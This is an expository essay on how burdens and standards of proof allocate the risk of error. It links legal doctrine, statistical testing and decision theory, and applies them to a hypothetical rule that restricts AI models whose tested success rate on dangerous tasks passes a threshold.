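# Burdens and standards of proof as choices about who bears the risk of error

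## The two errors and the two burdens

Legal systems use the burden of proof and the standard of proof to decide cases when the evidence leaves the facts in doubt. The burden determines which party must convince the decision-maker, and the standard determines how convincing the evidence must be. In most US civil suits, the standard is a preponderance of the evidence, which courts commonly read as more likely than not. In criminal trials, it is proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Agencies that fine companies or license products follow similar rules. The choice of rule cannot prevent mistakes, but it affects which party suffers more of them.

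The US Supreme Court described this choice in *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986), a libel case. Justice O'Connor wrote that if plaintiffs must prove a statement false, some will lose even though it was false, and if publishers must prove it true, some will lose even though it was true. The Court had reasoned in *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982) that the parties must know from the outset how a proceeding allocates the risk of error, so the standard of proof "necessarily must be calibrated in advance" (quoted in *Second-Order Proof Rules*, *Florida Law Review*, 2009).

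Radford (1988), in *Statistical Error and Legal Error*, recognised the two errors of a statistical test in the *Hepps* passage and based a model of trials on the resemblance. Statisticians can often calculate their error rates, which courts usually cannot do. The comparison is therefore useful to anyone drafting a rule that depends on a measurement, such as one that restricts an artificial intelligence (AI) model once its ability at some dangerous task passes a stated level.

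### False positives, false negatives and statistical tests

An official deciding whether someone has broken a rule can make two kinds of error. A false positive is finding a violation when the person complied, such as convicting an innocent defendant. A false negative is failing to find a violation that did occur, such as acquitting a guilty defendant.

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that is rejected only if the data count strongly enough against it. *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025), a chapter of a manual for US judges, illustrates this with the trial of the paediatrician Benjamin Spock for conspiracy to violate the Military Service Act. The court clerk had assembled a jury panel of 350 people, including 102 women, in a community where most eligible jurors were women. The null hypothesis is that the panel resembles 350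 random draws from a population that is half female, which would produce about 175 women. If that were true, the probability of getting a number at least this far from 175, called the p-value, would be practically zero. A statistician would therefore reject the null hypothesis and conclude that chance did not produce the panel.

The tester decides in advance how small a p-value must be to reject the null hypothesis. This threshold, called the significance level or alpha, is the highest probability the test allows of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. It is usually set at 5 percent. At that level, the test would reject the null hypothesis even for a panel with 155 women, since the p-value is about 4 percent. Alpha limits only one of the two errors. The other depends on the test's power, the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true.

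*Apples and Oranges* (Kaye 1987) gives numbers for both errors in an invented lawsuit. A supplier's computer chips came either from a poor machine, whose batches contain 50 percent working chips, or from a better one, whose batches contain 60 percent. If 100 chips are tested and the batch is attributed to the better machine only when at least 58 work, a batch from the poor machine passes about 5 percent of the time, which is alpha. A batch from the better machine fails 34 percent of the time, so the power is 66 percent. Lowering the cut-off to about 55 chips reduces the second error to 15 percent but raises the first to 16 percent. With 100 chips, any change in the cut-off that reduces one error raises the other, so reducing both requires testing more chips.

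### Producer's risk and consumer's risk

Engineers who inspect goods name the two errors after the people they harm. *Evaluation of measurement data* (OIML, 2012) sets out the vocabulary. It is the International Organization of Legal Metrology's edition of JCGM 106:2012, an international guide to deciding whether a measured item meets a requirement. Producer's risk is the probability of wrongly rejecting an item that meets the requirement, which loses the producer a sale. Consumer's risk is the probability of wrongly accepting an item that fails it, which leaves the consumer with a bad product. The guide also calls a wrong acceptance a "false positive", because a positive result in a laboratory is a pass. Courtroom usage is the reverse, so lawyers and engineers who discuss "false positives" may mean opposite things. Naming each error after the person it harms is safer.

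One of the guide's examples concerns a factory that makes precision resistors. About 90 percent of them have a resistance within the permitted range. The factory checks each one with a fast but imperfect meter, and accepts it only if the reading falls slightly inside the range. For an average hundred resistors the results are these:

| | Meets the requirement | Fails the requirement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
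| Accepted | 83 | 1 | 84 |
| Rejected | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The inspection rejects 7 of the 90 good resistors, so a good resistor has about an 8 percent chance of rejection. But 7 of the 16 rejected resistors are good, so a rejected resistor has a 44 percent chance of being good. In enforcement, the 8 percent corresponds to the chance that a compliant party is found in violation, and the 44 percent to the chance that a party found in violation was compliant.

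People often confuse these quantities, partly because both sound like "the chance of punishing the innocent". Radford's article quotes examples of each. One legal scholar describes the error rate among defendants who ought to win, taking a 95 percent confidence level to mean that 5 percent of them will lose. Two others describe the error rate among people convicted, worrying that one in every hundred will be innocent if juries need only be 99 percent sure.

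The gap between the two figures depends on how common violations are. If the meter's error rates stay the same but 990 of every thousand resistors are good, the inspection rejects 77 good ones and 9 bad ones. About 90 percent of the rejected resistors then met the requirement, because there are very few bad ones to find.

Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024), in *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012*, argue that the two kinds of error probability have different uses. Someone designing an inspection can cap the chance of rejecting a good item and the chance of accepting a bad one, usually at 5 or 10 percent, without knowing how many of each will arrive. Someone holding a test result knows the result but not the item's true quality, so they need the probability that the item is good or bad given that result. The drafter of a legal threshold is in the designer's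 position. They can write a rule that guarantees few compliant parties will be found in violation, but they would need to know how widespread violations are to guarantee that few of those found in violation were compliant.

Göb and colleagues also point out that the terms are defined in two ways. The JCGM guide calculates a producer's risk of 7 percent for the resistors because it divides the seven by all hundred items. The statistical vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) divides only by the items that meet the requirement, which gives 7 in 90. The ISO definition matches the alpha of a test whose null hypothesis is that the item complies.

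### The burdens of production and persuasion

In US law, "burden of proof" covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for the court to consider an issue. A plaintiff who offers nothing on an essential point loses without the jury weighing that point. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and the party that bears it loses if the evidence falls short of the standard of proof.

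The burden of persuasion matters most in close cases. When the evidence leaves the factfinder undecided about whether the standard of proof has been met, the party with the burden loses. Some of those verdicts will be wrong, and as Radford observes, all of the wrong ones go against that party. If the burden moves to the other party, the errors in these cases fall on that party instead.

A stricter standard makes the block larger. OIML gives the example of a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2 percent and a speed limit of 100 km/h. Police who want to be at least 99.9 percent sure that a driver was speeding should issue a ticket only for readings of about 107 km/h or more. A driver clocked at 103 was probably speeding but gets no ticket. If drivers instead had to prove with the same certainty that they had kept to the limit, they would need a reading of about 94 or less, and drivers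 clocked at 97 or 103 would both be fined. For every reading between 94 and 107, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Engineers call the space between the legal limit and the cut-off for action a guard band. They also use a rule called "shared risk", which has no guard band and compares the reading directly with the limit. Near the limit, that rule can be wrong up to half the time, in either direction.

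### A test of 200 tasks

The same arithmetic applies to an AI model. Suppose a rule restricts any model whose true success rate on a class of dangerous tasks is above 50 percent. The true rate is the share of such tasks the model would complete if the supply were unlimited. A tester can run only some of them, say 200, so the score will differ from the true rate by chance.

The standard error measures the typical size of that luck. For a success rate p and n tasks it is √(p(1−p)/n), which for a rate near 50 percent and 200 tasks comes to about 3.5 percentage points. One-sided 95 percent confidence, meaning an alpha of 5 percent with attention to one direction only, requires a score about 1.64 standard errors from the limit, or 5.8 points. To prove that the model is above the limit, someone needs a score above about 55.8 percent. To prove that it is below, someone needs a score under about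 44.2 percent. (These figures rest on the normal approximation; an exact calculation moves the edges by about one task.)

When a model scores between 44.2 and 55.8 percent, neither side can prove its claim, so whoever bears the burden of proof loses. For example, a developer may release a model that scores 53 percent if the government must prove that the model crossed the limit. If the developer must instead prove that the model stays within the limit, it may not release the same model with the same test result.

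Who bears the burden greatly affects the error rates. Suppose a model's true rate is 55 percent, so the rule ought to restrict it. If the government has the burden, the 200-task test fails to establish the violation about 59 percent of the time. If the developer has the burden, the model escapes restriction about once in a thousand tests. A harmless model with a true rate of 45 percent is almost never wrongly restricted when the government has the burden, but it is denied approval about 59 percent of the time when the developer has it.

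With 800 tasks, the standard error falls to about 1.8 points and the undecided band narrows to between 47.1 and 52.9 percent. The government would then miss the 55 percent model about 12 percent of the time. But the band only halves when the number of tasks quadruples, and no finite number closes it. The band also accounts only for random error because, as Kaye and Stern stress, standard errors leave out systematic error. If the 200 tasks are easier than the ones the rule is meant to cover, the score will be too high by an amount the calculation doesn't include, and running 800 equally easy tasks will not correct this.

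### The correspondence, and where it gives way

The example suggests a simple translation between law and statistics. The burden of persuasion determines the null hypothesis, and the standard of proof determines alpha, the error rate that the test tolerates. According to Radford, the presumption of innocence serves as the null hypothesis in a criminal trial, and in a civil trial the null hypothesis is that the party without the burden should win. For the AI model, the null hypothesis is "the model is within the limit" if the government bears the burden, and "the model is over the limit" if the developer does. Which value of alpha corresponds to each legal standard is disputed.

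The second half of this analogy is weaker. A preponderance standard concerns how probable a claim is given the evidence, whereas alpha concerns how probable the evidence would be given a claim. For the model that scored 53 percent, OIML's method would put the probability that its true rate exceeds 50 percent at roughly 80 percent, if the tester knew nothing else about the model. That easily meets a preponderance standard, but the score is well inside the undecided band of the 95 percent test. A regulator who writes "95 percent confidence" into a civil rule therefore sets a much more demanding standard than the ordinary civil one, perhaps without intending to.

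Kaye illustrates the point with the two chip machines. If the poor machine makes twice as many batches as the better one, the 5 percent test reaches the wrong answer in about 15 percent of all cases, and a test that equalises the two error rates does so in 16 percent. A rule that picks whichever machine is more probable errs in 14 percent. The differences are small here, but only the third rule takes account of how many batches each machine makes, and Kaye thinks this rule expresses the civil standard. Courts have recognised some of this. *Error Costs, Legal Standards of Proof and Statistical Significance* (Kobayashi, Gelbach and Burtis, 2017) cites a unanimous Supreme Court decision that refused to let statistical significance define which facts are material in a securities suit.

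The constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe also objected on principle. He argued that a trial is partly a social ritual, and that there may be something immoral about announcing a measurable doubt while convicting someone. Radford replied that the doubt exists whether or not anyone announces it. The reply seems right as far as it goes, and Tribe's worry hardly applies to product inspection, where the tolerated errors are openly stated in published standards. There is also a more practical difficulty. Most trials depend on witnesses and documents whose error rates nobody has measured, so a court could not calculate its alpha, whereas a tester who has run a model on 200 suitably chosen tasks can.

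## Turning a standard of proof into an error tolerance

The 95 percent in the 200-task example came from statistical custom. The law professor John Kaplan showed in a 1968 article how to derive such a figure from the harm each kind of mistake does. In *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, Jellema (2025) credits the approach to Kaplan and to Alan Cullison, who reached it independently at about the same time.

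Suppose a decision-maker believes that a party broke a rule with probability p. Let F be the cost of a false finding against a compliant party, and M the cost of missing a real violation. A finding against the party is mistaken with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Letting the party off is mistaken with probability p, so its expected cost is pM. The finding is the cheaper choice when (1 − p)F is less than pM, which rearranges to:

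p > 1 / (1 + M/F)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5, which is the preponderance standard. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer. If this means that a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, M/F is 0.1 and the cut-off is about 0.91. A juror who is 85 percent sure of guilt should then acquit, because the expected harm is 1.5 (0.15 × 10) from convicting and 0.85 (0.85 × 1) from acquitting. At 95 percent, the expected harm is 0.5 from convicting and 0.95 from acquitting, so the juror should convict.

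The formula also works backwards. A standard of p implies that a false finding is p/(1 − p) times as bad as a missed violation, which is 3 times at 75 percent, 19 times at 95 percent and 99 times at 99 percent. A regulator who demands 95 percent certainty before restricting an AI model is therefore acting as if restricting a harmless model were 19 times as bad as failing to restrict a dangerous one. That ratio may be right for some capabilities, but it would be odd for one that could cause many deaths.

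Nobody has measured Blackstone's ratio of ten to one. Jellema notes that Voltaire preferred acquitting two guilty people to condemning one innocent person, and that Benjamin Franklin put the number at a hundred. If those numbers are read as how many times worse a wrongful conviction is than a wrongful acquittal, they give standards of 67 and 99 percent. Hazel (2024), in *Asymmetric Error Costs in Civil Law*, cites many estimates of the cost of crime and a few of the cost of wrongful convictions, but knows of none for wrongful acquittals. The ratio is a value judgement, and the formula only shows which standard follows from it.

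### Counting correct decisions

Kaplan's version includes only the mistakes. Laurence Tribe and later critics objected that a trial has four possible outcomes, and that convicting a guilty person or acquitting an innocent one also has some value. Tribe's formula has the same structure but measures each mistake against the correct decision in the same case. F becomes the value of acquitting an innocent person minus the value of convicting one, and M becomes the value of convicting a guilty person minus the value of acquitting one.

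Jellema takes an example from the legal scholar Erik Lillquist, who gives a true conviction a value of 1, a true acquittal 0, a false conviction −10 and a false acquittal −1. The false conviction is still rated ten times as bad as the false acquittal, but acquitting a guilty person now loses 2 points, because society suffers the −1 and forgoes the +1. F is 10 and M is 2, so the standard falls from 91 to 83 percent. Larry Laudan and Harry Saunders collected proposals that accept the ten-to-one ratio but value correct verdicts differently, and the resulting standards range from 55 to 95 percent. They argued that some plausible values would put the criminal standard below 50 percent.

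DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, gives a technical reason for using differences. Utility scales, like the Celsius scale, have no natural zero, and 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. So "ten times worse" has no definite meaning until someone specifies what each error is compared with. For an AI rule, the drafter should compare restricting a harmless model with leaving it on the market, and missing a dangerous model with catching it. If catching it would prevent little harm, perhaps because similar models are already available, M is small and the standard should be high.

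### How courts justify the three standards

The US Supreme Court has explained its standards of proof in much the same terms, though without numbers. In *In re Winship* (1970), a New York judge had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112 from a woman's pocketbook, so the boy faced up to six years in a training school. Counsel objected that the evidence did not prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The judge agreed but applied the lower standard, replying, "Our statute says a preponderance and a preponderance it is." The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt in criminal trials and in juvenile proceedings of this kind. It reasoned that the accused could lose both liberty and reputation, and that the public would lose respect for the criminal law if it doubted whether convicted people were guilty.

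In his separate opinion, Justice Harlan cited Kaplan's article and argued that the choice of a standard should reflect the "comparative social disutility" of the two errors. He thought that in a private suit for money, a mistaken verdict for the defendant is generally no worse than one for the plaintiff, so a preponderance is enough. Convicting an innocent person is far worse than freeing a guilty one, so criminal trials need a higher standard.

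The standard between these two is usually called "clear and convincing evidence". The Court adopted it for indefinite commitment to a mental hospital in *Addington v. Texas* (1979). It described a continuum in which the parties to an ordinary civil suit share the risk of error roughly equally, while society takes on almost all of that risk in a criminal case. The Court found a preponderance too low a standard for commitment because wrongful confinement could injure the individual much more than wrongful release could harm the state.

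The Court also declined to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. It reasoned that doctors and relatives can notice a mistaken commitment and get it corrected, and that release may not benefit someone who is seriously ill. Both reasons concern the harm done by each kind of error. The Court's other reason was that psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never be able to prove dangerousness beyond a reasonable doubt. Kaplan's formula has no term for how hard a fact is to prove. If the best available evidence could never raise p above 0.85, adopting a 0.91 standard would amount to deciding never to act, so a drafter should check for this first.

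Permanence mattered most in *Santosky v. Kramer*, where New York had used a preponderance standard to end two parents' rights over their children. The Court required at least clear and convincing evidence, noting that commitment, deportation and loss of citizenship are reversible to some degree, whereas the loss of parental rights was final. It also said that lawyers, hearings and appeals could not make up for a low standard. Only the standard determines how sure the judge must be, however much information those procedures provide.

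*E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025) limits this reasoning. Sales representatives for a food distributor sued for overtime, and the company argued that they were outside salesmen, who are exempt. A federal appeals court required the employer to prove the exemption by clear and convincing evidence, the only appeals court to do so among those that had considered the question. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. A preponderance is the default in US civil litigation, and the Court identified three main exceptions: a statute sets a higher standard, the Constitution requires one, or the government seeks unusually coercive action against an individual, such as taking away citizenship. The workers argued that fair wages serve the public interest and that employers control most of the evidence. The Court rejected both arguments, noting that the same is true in employment discrimination suits,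 where a preponderance suffices.

If a statute on AI creates a civil violation without specifying the standard of proof, a court will usually apply preponderance of the evidence. The Court's list of preponderance cases includes a government suit for a civil penalty.

Hazel thinks that the assumption that errors in either direction do equal harm fails in much of civil law, including defamation, antitrust and patent disputes. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court decided that wrongly punishing speech about public officials does more damage than wrongly tolerating a false statement. It raised the standard of proof, made the plaintiff prove that the statement was false and that the publisher knew this or recklessly disregarded the truth, and had appeal judges review the facts independently. Hazel thinks that raising the standard is the least reliable of these tools and that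 courts rely on it too much.

### Putting numbers on the standards

One reason for unreliability is that people disagree about what the standards mean. For *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Judge Jack Weinstein informally asked the federal judges of the Eastern District of New York what probability each standard represents. Schachtman Law's *Reinventing the Burden of Proof*, a lawyer's commentary, takes their answers as evidence that judges do not agree on the probability that corresponds to reasonable doubt. Scholars mostly place that probability between 90 and 99 percent, according to Jellema. Laudan found that US courts had explained reasonable doubt in at least six ways, as Dei Vecchi recounts in *Laudan's Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People*. Some judges described it as a doubt that would make a prudent person hesitate to act, others as a high probability, and others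 as a notion that needs no explanation.

Jurors may be no clearer about the three standards. The Court conceded in *Addington* that there were no directly relevant studies of how jurors understand them, and that the standards' effect on verdicts might be unknowable. It supposed that people understand the difference between a preponderance and reasonable doubt better than where the intermediate standard lies.

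A tester can avoid this vagueness by stating the required probability in the rule. In the 200-task example, suppose the tester considers all true rates equally plausible before the test (a flat prior). After the test, the tester's beliefs form a bell curve centred on the score, with a standard deviation of one standard error. To be 75 percent sure that the true rate is above 50, the tester needs a score of 52.4, which is 0.67 standard errors above 50. To be 91 percent sure, the tester needs a score of 54.7, which is 1.34 standard errors above 50.

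The table gives the score the government would need at each standard. The 75 percent figure for clear and convincing evidence is only illustrative. The last two columns give the chance of error for a model five points over the limit and for one five points under it.

| Standard | Probability required | Score needed on 200 tasks | Chance of missing a 55% model | Chance of a false finding against a 45% model |
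|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance | Over 50% | Above 50.0% | 8% | 8% |
| Clear and convincing | 75% | About 52.4% | 23% | 2% |
| Reasonable doubt, at ten to one | 91% | About 54.7% | 47% | 0.3% |
| Conventional statistical test | 95% | About 55.8% | 59% | 0.1% |

With a flat prior, requiring a probability of p gives the same cut-off as a one-sided test with an alpha of 1 − p. The preponderance standard therefore corresponds to an alpha of 50 percent, the 75 percent standard to 25 percent and the ten-to-one standard to 9 percent. An alpha of 50 percent is less reckless than it sounds, because it describes a model exactly at the limit, where a mistake in either direction probably matters least, and the risk to a compliant model falls quickly with distance from the limit. A judge who reads proof beyond reasonable doubt as 90 percent needs a score of about 54.5, while one who reads it as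 99 percent needs about 58.2.

A developer who bears the burden of persuasion must score below 50.0 percent under a preponderance standard, below about 47.6 percent under a 75 percent standard, and below about 45.3 percent under a 91 percent standard. Under a preponderance standard, who bears the burden affects the outcome only when the model completes exactly 100 of the 200 tasks, which would happen in about one test in eighteen even if its true rate were exactly 50 percent. The choice of who bears the burden therefore matters very little when a legislature adopts a preponderance standard for a measured quantity. But under a 91 percent standard, it determines the outcome whenever the model scores between about 45.3 and 54.7 percent.

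These cut-offs depend partly on the flat prior. Suppose earlier models of the same type had true rates of around 40 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A tester who takes that history into account will be more sceptical of a high score, so the cut-off rises from 50.0 to about 51.3 percent under a preponderance standard, and from 54.7 to about 56.3 percent under a 91 percent standard. Fixing the cut-off in advance therefore also fixes an assumption about the models that will take the test, whether or not the rule's drafter thought about them.

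### Why a standard does not fix the ratio of errors

DeKay showed that a 91 percent standard need not lead courts to free ten guilty people for every innocent person they convict, which Blackstone can be read as setting as a target for the whole system. Many writers have assumed that it would. The ratio of errors also depends on how well juries distinguish guilty from innocent defendants and on how many defendants are guilty, so it can take any value even when the standard is fixed at 91 percent.

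The same standard of proof can produce different ratios of false acquittals to false convictions, depending on the cases a court hears. Suppose that the standard is 0.91 and that juries' probabilities are calibrated, so that 95 of every 100 defendants given a 0.95 probability of guilt are guilty. One court hears 100 cases at 0.95 and 100 at 0.60. It convicts everyone in the first group, including 5 innocent people, and acquits everyone in the second, including 60 guilty people, which is twelve false acquittals for each false conviction. Another court hears 100 cases at 0.92 and 100 at 0.02. It convicts 8 innocent people and acquits 2 guilty ones, which is four false convictions for each false acquittal.

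The second court applied its standard correctly. If a false conviction counts as 10 units of harm and a false acquittal as 1, its mistakes do 82 units of harm in total. It could avoid convicting any innocent people by acquitting all 200 defendants, but 94 guilty people would then go free, which counts as 94 units. Forcing the errors towards Blackstone's ratio would do more harm by Blackstone's own valuation. DeKay concludes that probability cut-offs are sound and that the mistake is to aim for a particular ratio of errors.

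A calibrated 91 percent standard does guarantee that no more than 9 percent of the people convicted are innocent. The figures in the two courts are 5 and 8 percent. As with the resistors, this share differs from the risk to those who complied. The first court convicts 5 of its 45 innocent defendants, or 11 percent, and the second convicts 8 of 106.

Some critics say Harlan's opinion in *Winship* confuses costs with frequencies. DeKay defends it. Harlan correctly claimed that a lower standard means relatively fewer false acquittals and more false convictions, but he did not claim that any standard yields a particular ratio. Laudan blamed the reasonable-doubt standard for too many false acquittals. Dei Vecchi replies that even if there are as many as Laudan thought, Laudan gave no good reason to attribute that number to the standard. Rules that exclude evidence can also produce false acquittals.

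The evidence scholar Ronald Allen goes further in *Larry Laudan, the Pursuit of Truth, and the Meaninglessness of Burdens* (2025), concluding that burdens of persuasion, taken alone, are "largely meaningless". Allen points out that a cut-off of 0.5 minimises errors only if the cases that reach trial are suitably balanced. If defendants are more averse to risk than plaintiffs, those with good defences may settle, leaving mostly deserving plaintiffs at trial. In Allen's illustration, a cut-off of about 0.40 would then produce fewer errors. Every ruling on evidence shifts the balance again, and the parties change their behaviour when the standard changes.

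The illustration works because the factfinders' probabilities are not calibrated. If deserving plaintiffs outnumber deserving defendants among the cases that a jury rates at 0.45, that rating is too low, and a jury that knew who tends to go to trial would raise it. Allen is surely right that real juries do not know this. But the conclusion is too strong even for trials, since a stricter standard applied to the same cases by the same factfinders cannot increase false findings. It fits a capability test even less well, because the error rates in the table do not depend on which developers submit models.

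### Comparing explanations instead of probabilities

Other critics deny that a standard of proof is a probability. Allen and Stein (2013), in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, argue that judges and jurors compare the parties' stories and choose the one that makes more sense, based on how coherent each story is, how well it explains what caused the events, and how much of the evidence it covers. Allen and Stein call this "relative plausibility", a theory that Allen has also defended with Michael Pardo. They think it describes what courts do and keeps attention on the facts of the case rather than the general frequency of events. Cases that rest on statistics alone are a separate difficulty for the probability account.

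Their main example is the conjunction paradox. A plaintiff claims that the defendant agreed to deliver some goods and failed to do so. On the evidence, each of these two elements has a probability of 0.7, and they are independent. Under the usual legal understanding, the plaintiff wins because each element has been proved by a preponderance of the evidence. But the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, so a court that applied the 0.5 cut-off to the whole claim would find for the defendant.

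Edward Cheng, another evidence scholar, tried to remove the paradox while keeping probability. In his 2013 account, the court divides the probability of the plaintiff's story by that of the defendant's, and the plaintiff wins if the ratio is above 1. The defendant must offer a definite story, such as that there was a contract and the goods arrived, and may not combine every way the plaintiff could be wrong into a single alternative. That story has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, against 0.49 for the plaintiff's, so the plaintiff wins with a ratio of seven to three.

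Schachtman Law objects that defendants need not offer a story. Suppose a patient cites weak reports to blame a drug for a disease, and the manufacturer's lawyer discredits the reports in cross-examination but presents no evidence that the drug is safe. The commentary gives the defendant's story a probability of zero, which leaves Cheng's ratio undefined, although the manufacturer should clearly win. This objection seems to mistake an absence of evidence for a probability of zero. The drug may well be harmless even if the manufacturer hasn't proved it. A more serious problem is that the most likely of several stories can still be probably false. If the plaintiff's account has a probability of 0.4 and two rivals have 0.3 each, the plaintiff wins under Cheng's rule, and such verdicts will be wrong 60 percent of the time.

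A probabilist can also accept the 0.49. In a hundred contract suits like the one above, only 49 plaintiffs would deserve to win, but a court that checked each element separately would find for all hundred. With three independent elements at 0.7, only 34 would deserve to win. On this view, the legal rule is flawed. The flaw matters less in practice because the same witnesses and documents often support several elements, so the elements are seldom independent. Still, a statute that restricts a model only if it is both dangerous and poorly safeguarded should specify whether the standard of proof applies to each condition or to the two together.

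Another reply is that the formula is meant for lawmakers. Tribe, though a critic of mathematics at trial, wrote that a lawmaker would use a model such as Kaplan's to set standards for the whole system, but a factfinder would not use it to decide a single case. Allen and Stein similarly allow that mathematical probability can help policymakers assess how a set of rules performs. A legislature could therefore choose its standard by weighing the harms of error and leave juries to compare stories.

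The accounts largely agree when the limit is a measured one. The model's true success rate is either above 50 percent or it isn't, so there are only two stories to compare. Cheng's ratio is then above 1 exactly when the probability of a violation is above 0.5, and requiring a ratio of ten gives Kaplan's 91 percent. The accounts disagree again when the parties dispute what the score means. A developer may say that the model failed 110 tasks because it lacks the ability, while the government says that the testers gave it poor instructions. Running more tasks under the same instructions would not settle that dispute, and a judge would probably have to decide which explanation better fits the rest of the evidence.

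## Choosing the tolerance by its effect on behaviour

Kaplan's formula weighs the two possible mistakes in a case that is already before the court. By then the verdict comes too late to prevent the harm, but it can still influence other people, who learn how courts decide and adjust what they do. In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) argues that lawmakers should therefore choose how much evidence to require based on how the requirement affects people's behaviour before any case arises. He finds that this approach has almost nothing in common with the usual standards.

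### Deterrence and chilling

In Kaplow's model, some people have the chance to do something harmful, such as dumping toxic waste in a river, and others to do something harmless that looks similar. Inspectors catch a share of the people who do either. A court then weighs the evidence, which tends to be stronger against people who did harm. It imposes a sanction if the evidence is stronger than a cut-off, which Kaplow calls the evidence threshold.

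People act only if they gain more than the expected sanction, which is the chance that inspectors catch them, multiplied by the chance that the court then finds them liable and by the size of the sanction. A lower evidence threshold makes liability more likely for everyone who comes to court, so it deters some harmful acts but also discourages some harmless ones, an effect Kaplow calls chilling. For example, doctors who fear mistaken malpractice verdicts may turn away high-risk patients.

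Suppose a lower threshold raises the expected sanction from 100 to 110 for an act that does 300 units of harm. This deters only people who would have gained between 100 and 110 from the act. For each of them, society avoids 300 units of harm and loses a benefit of about 105, a net gain of about 195. Suppose it also raises the expected sanction for a harmless act from 10 to 12. Each person who gives up such an act loses about 11. The lower threshold is worthwhile if it deters fewer than about 18 harmless acts for each harmful one.

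As the threshold falls, deterring each additional harmful act gains less, and chilling each additional harmless one loses more. If the expected sanctions had already reached 275 and 60, deterring another harmful act would gain only about 20, while chilling another harmless one would lose about 61. The effect also depends on how many people are close to the margin. If almost every factory already obeys the law, or almost every factory ignores it, a slightly lower threshold will hardly affect dumping. The threshold is best set where the loss from the extra chilling caused by lowering it further would equal the gain from the extra deterrence.

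The best threshold depends on how many more or fewer people would act if it moved. The calculation does not include the probability that a particular defendant is liable, which depends on how many harmful and harmless acts reach the court. When an act is extremely harmful and few harmless acts resemble it, the best threshold could require a finding against someone who is probably innocent. Kaplow accepts this because the model counts only people's welfare. Anyone who thinks defendants have a right not to be punished on weak evidence will reject it, at least for criminal trials.

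Kaplow also disputes the reasoning in *Winship* that serious consequences for the accused call for a high standard. If the harm, the private benefits and the sanction all increase tenfold, the gains from deterrence and the losses from chilling grow by the same factor, so the best threshold stays the same. If only the harm grows, the best threshold falls.

A stricter standard can increase the number of false findings if it changes which cases arise, though it cannot do so when applied to the same cases. Suppose that companies launching a harmless product face a 10 percent chance of a false finding, and that only 100 companies are willing to launch one. Courts then make 10 false findings. If a stricter standard halves the risk to 5 percent and 400 companies launch, courts make 20. False findings double, even though each company is safer and the public has 300 more products. Kaplow (2012), in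 *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, a mathematical companion to the article, describes another way this can happen. When police investigate only after a crime, a stricter standard may lead to more crimes, more investigations and so more innocent suspects.

The companion paper also finds that lawmakers can usually reduce chilling without losing deterrence by raising both the sanction and the evidence threshold. For example, a stricter threshold might cut the chance of liability from 80 to 60 percent for people who did harm and from 10 to 3 percent for people who did not. Raising the fine by one-third would then restore the original deterrence, and the expected fine for a harmless act would still be 60 percent lower than before.

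### Rules on future conduct

Licensing is different because an agency that refuses a licence, and can enforce the refusal, prevents the harm by stopping the applicant from acting. The probability that this applicant would do harm therefore matters directly, and Kaplow's best threshold comes close to Kaplan's formula. If harmful and harmless applicants gain the same average benefit from a licence, the agency should refuse whenever the probability of harm exceeds that benefit divided by the size of the harm. With a benefit of 105, the cut-off is 35 percent for a harm of 300 and 3.5 percent for a harm of 3,000. Kaplow gives the example of a driving examiner, who should be surer that an applicant is safe before licensing them to carry hazardous substances than before issuing an ordinary licence.

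Most licensing rules also affect what people do before they apply for a licence. Few companies will pay to develop a drug they expect the regulator to reject. For these mixed cases, Kaplow proposes adding the effects on earlier behaviour to the effects of the decision itself.

### Approval as a screen

A company can pass a test by luck even if it knows that its product is worthless. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, works out when it would pay to try. The regulator announces a test, and the company, which knows how good its product is, decides whether to pay for a trial. A worthless product passes with probability alpha, so the company expects to earn alpha times the profit from approval. It stays away if that is less than the cost of the trial. The alpha that just deters it is therefore:

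alpha = cost of the trial / profit from approval

If a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion, the deterring alpha is 5 percent, the point at which a company with an ineffective product would expect only to break even. With an alpha of 10 percent, that company would expect to earn $100 million from the trial, so it would apply. With 2.5 percent, it would expect to earn only $25 million and would not apply. A company with a useful product has a better chance of passing, so it still has a reason to apply at 5 percent.

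In this model, alpha limits mistakes mainly by keeping bad products out of trials. Tetenov gives this as a reason to limit alpha but considers the conventional 5 percent arbitrary. Justifying 5 percent by the relative harm of the two errors would require a ratio of 19 to one under Kaplan's formula, or 102 to one if each error counts in proportion to its size.

The argument is strongest when bad ideas are almost unlimited. Anyone can invent thousands of useless education reforms, for example, and a lax test would make it profitable to try them. A regulator who believed bad ideas were less common would do better with a somewhat higher alpha, accepting a few slightly harmful products to approve more good ones.

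In *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, Tetenov (2017) estimates the ratio of trial cost to drug earnings for final-stage drug trials. An average trial programme cost $119.2 million and an average approved drug earned about $802 million, which gives an alpha of 14.9 percent. Drugs in the top tenth by sales earn about 5.5 times as much, so their alpha is 2.7 percent.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) shows how a trial's cost can stop deterring makers of worthless drugs. In its example, a trial costs $10 million and leads to approval for 5 percent of worthless drugs and 80 percent of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, the maker of a worthless drug would lose $5 million on average and does not apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company would gain $40 million on average, so it applies. If 20 worthless drugs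 then enter trials for every effective one, 56 percent of approved drugs will be worthless, although the test has not changed.

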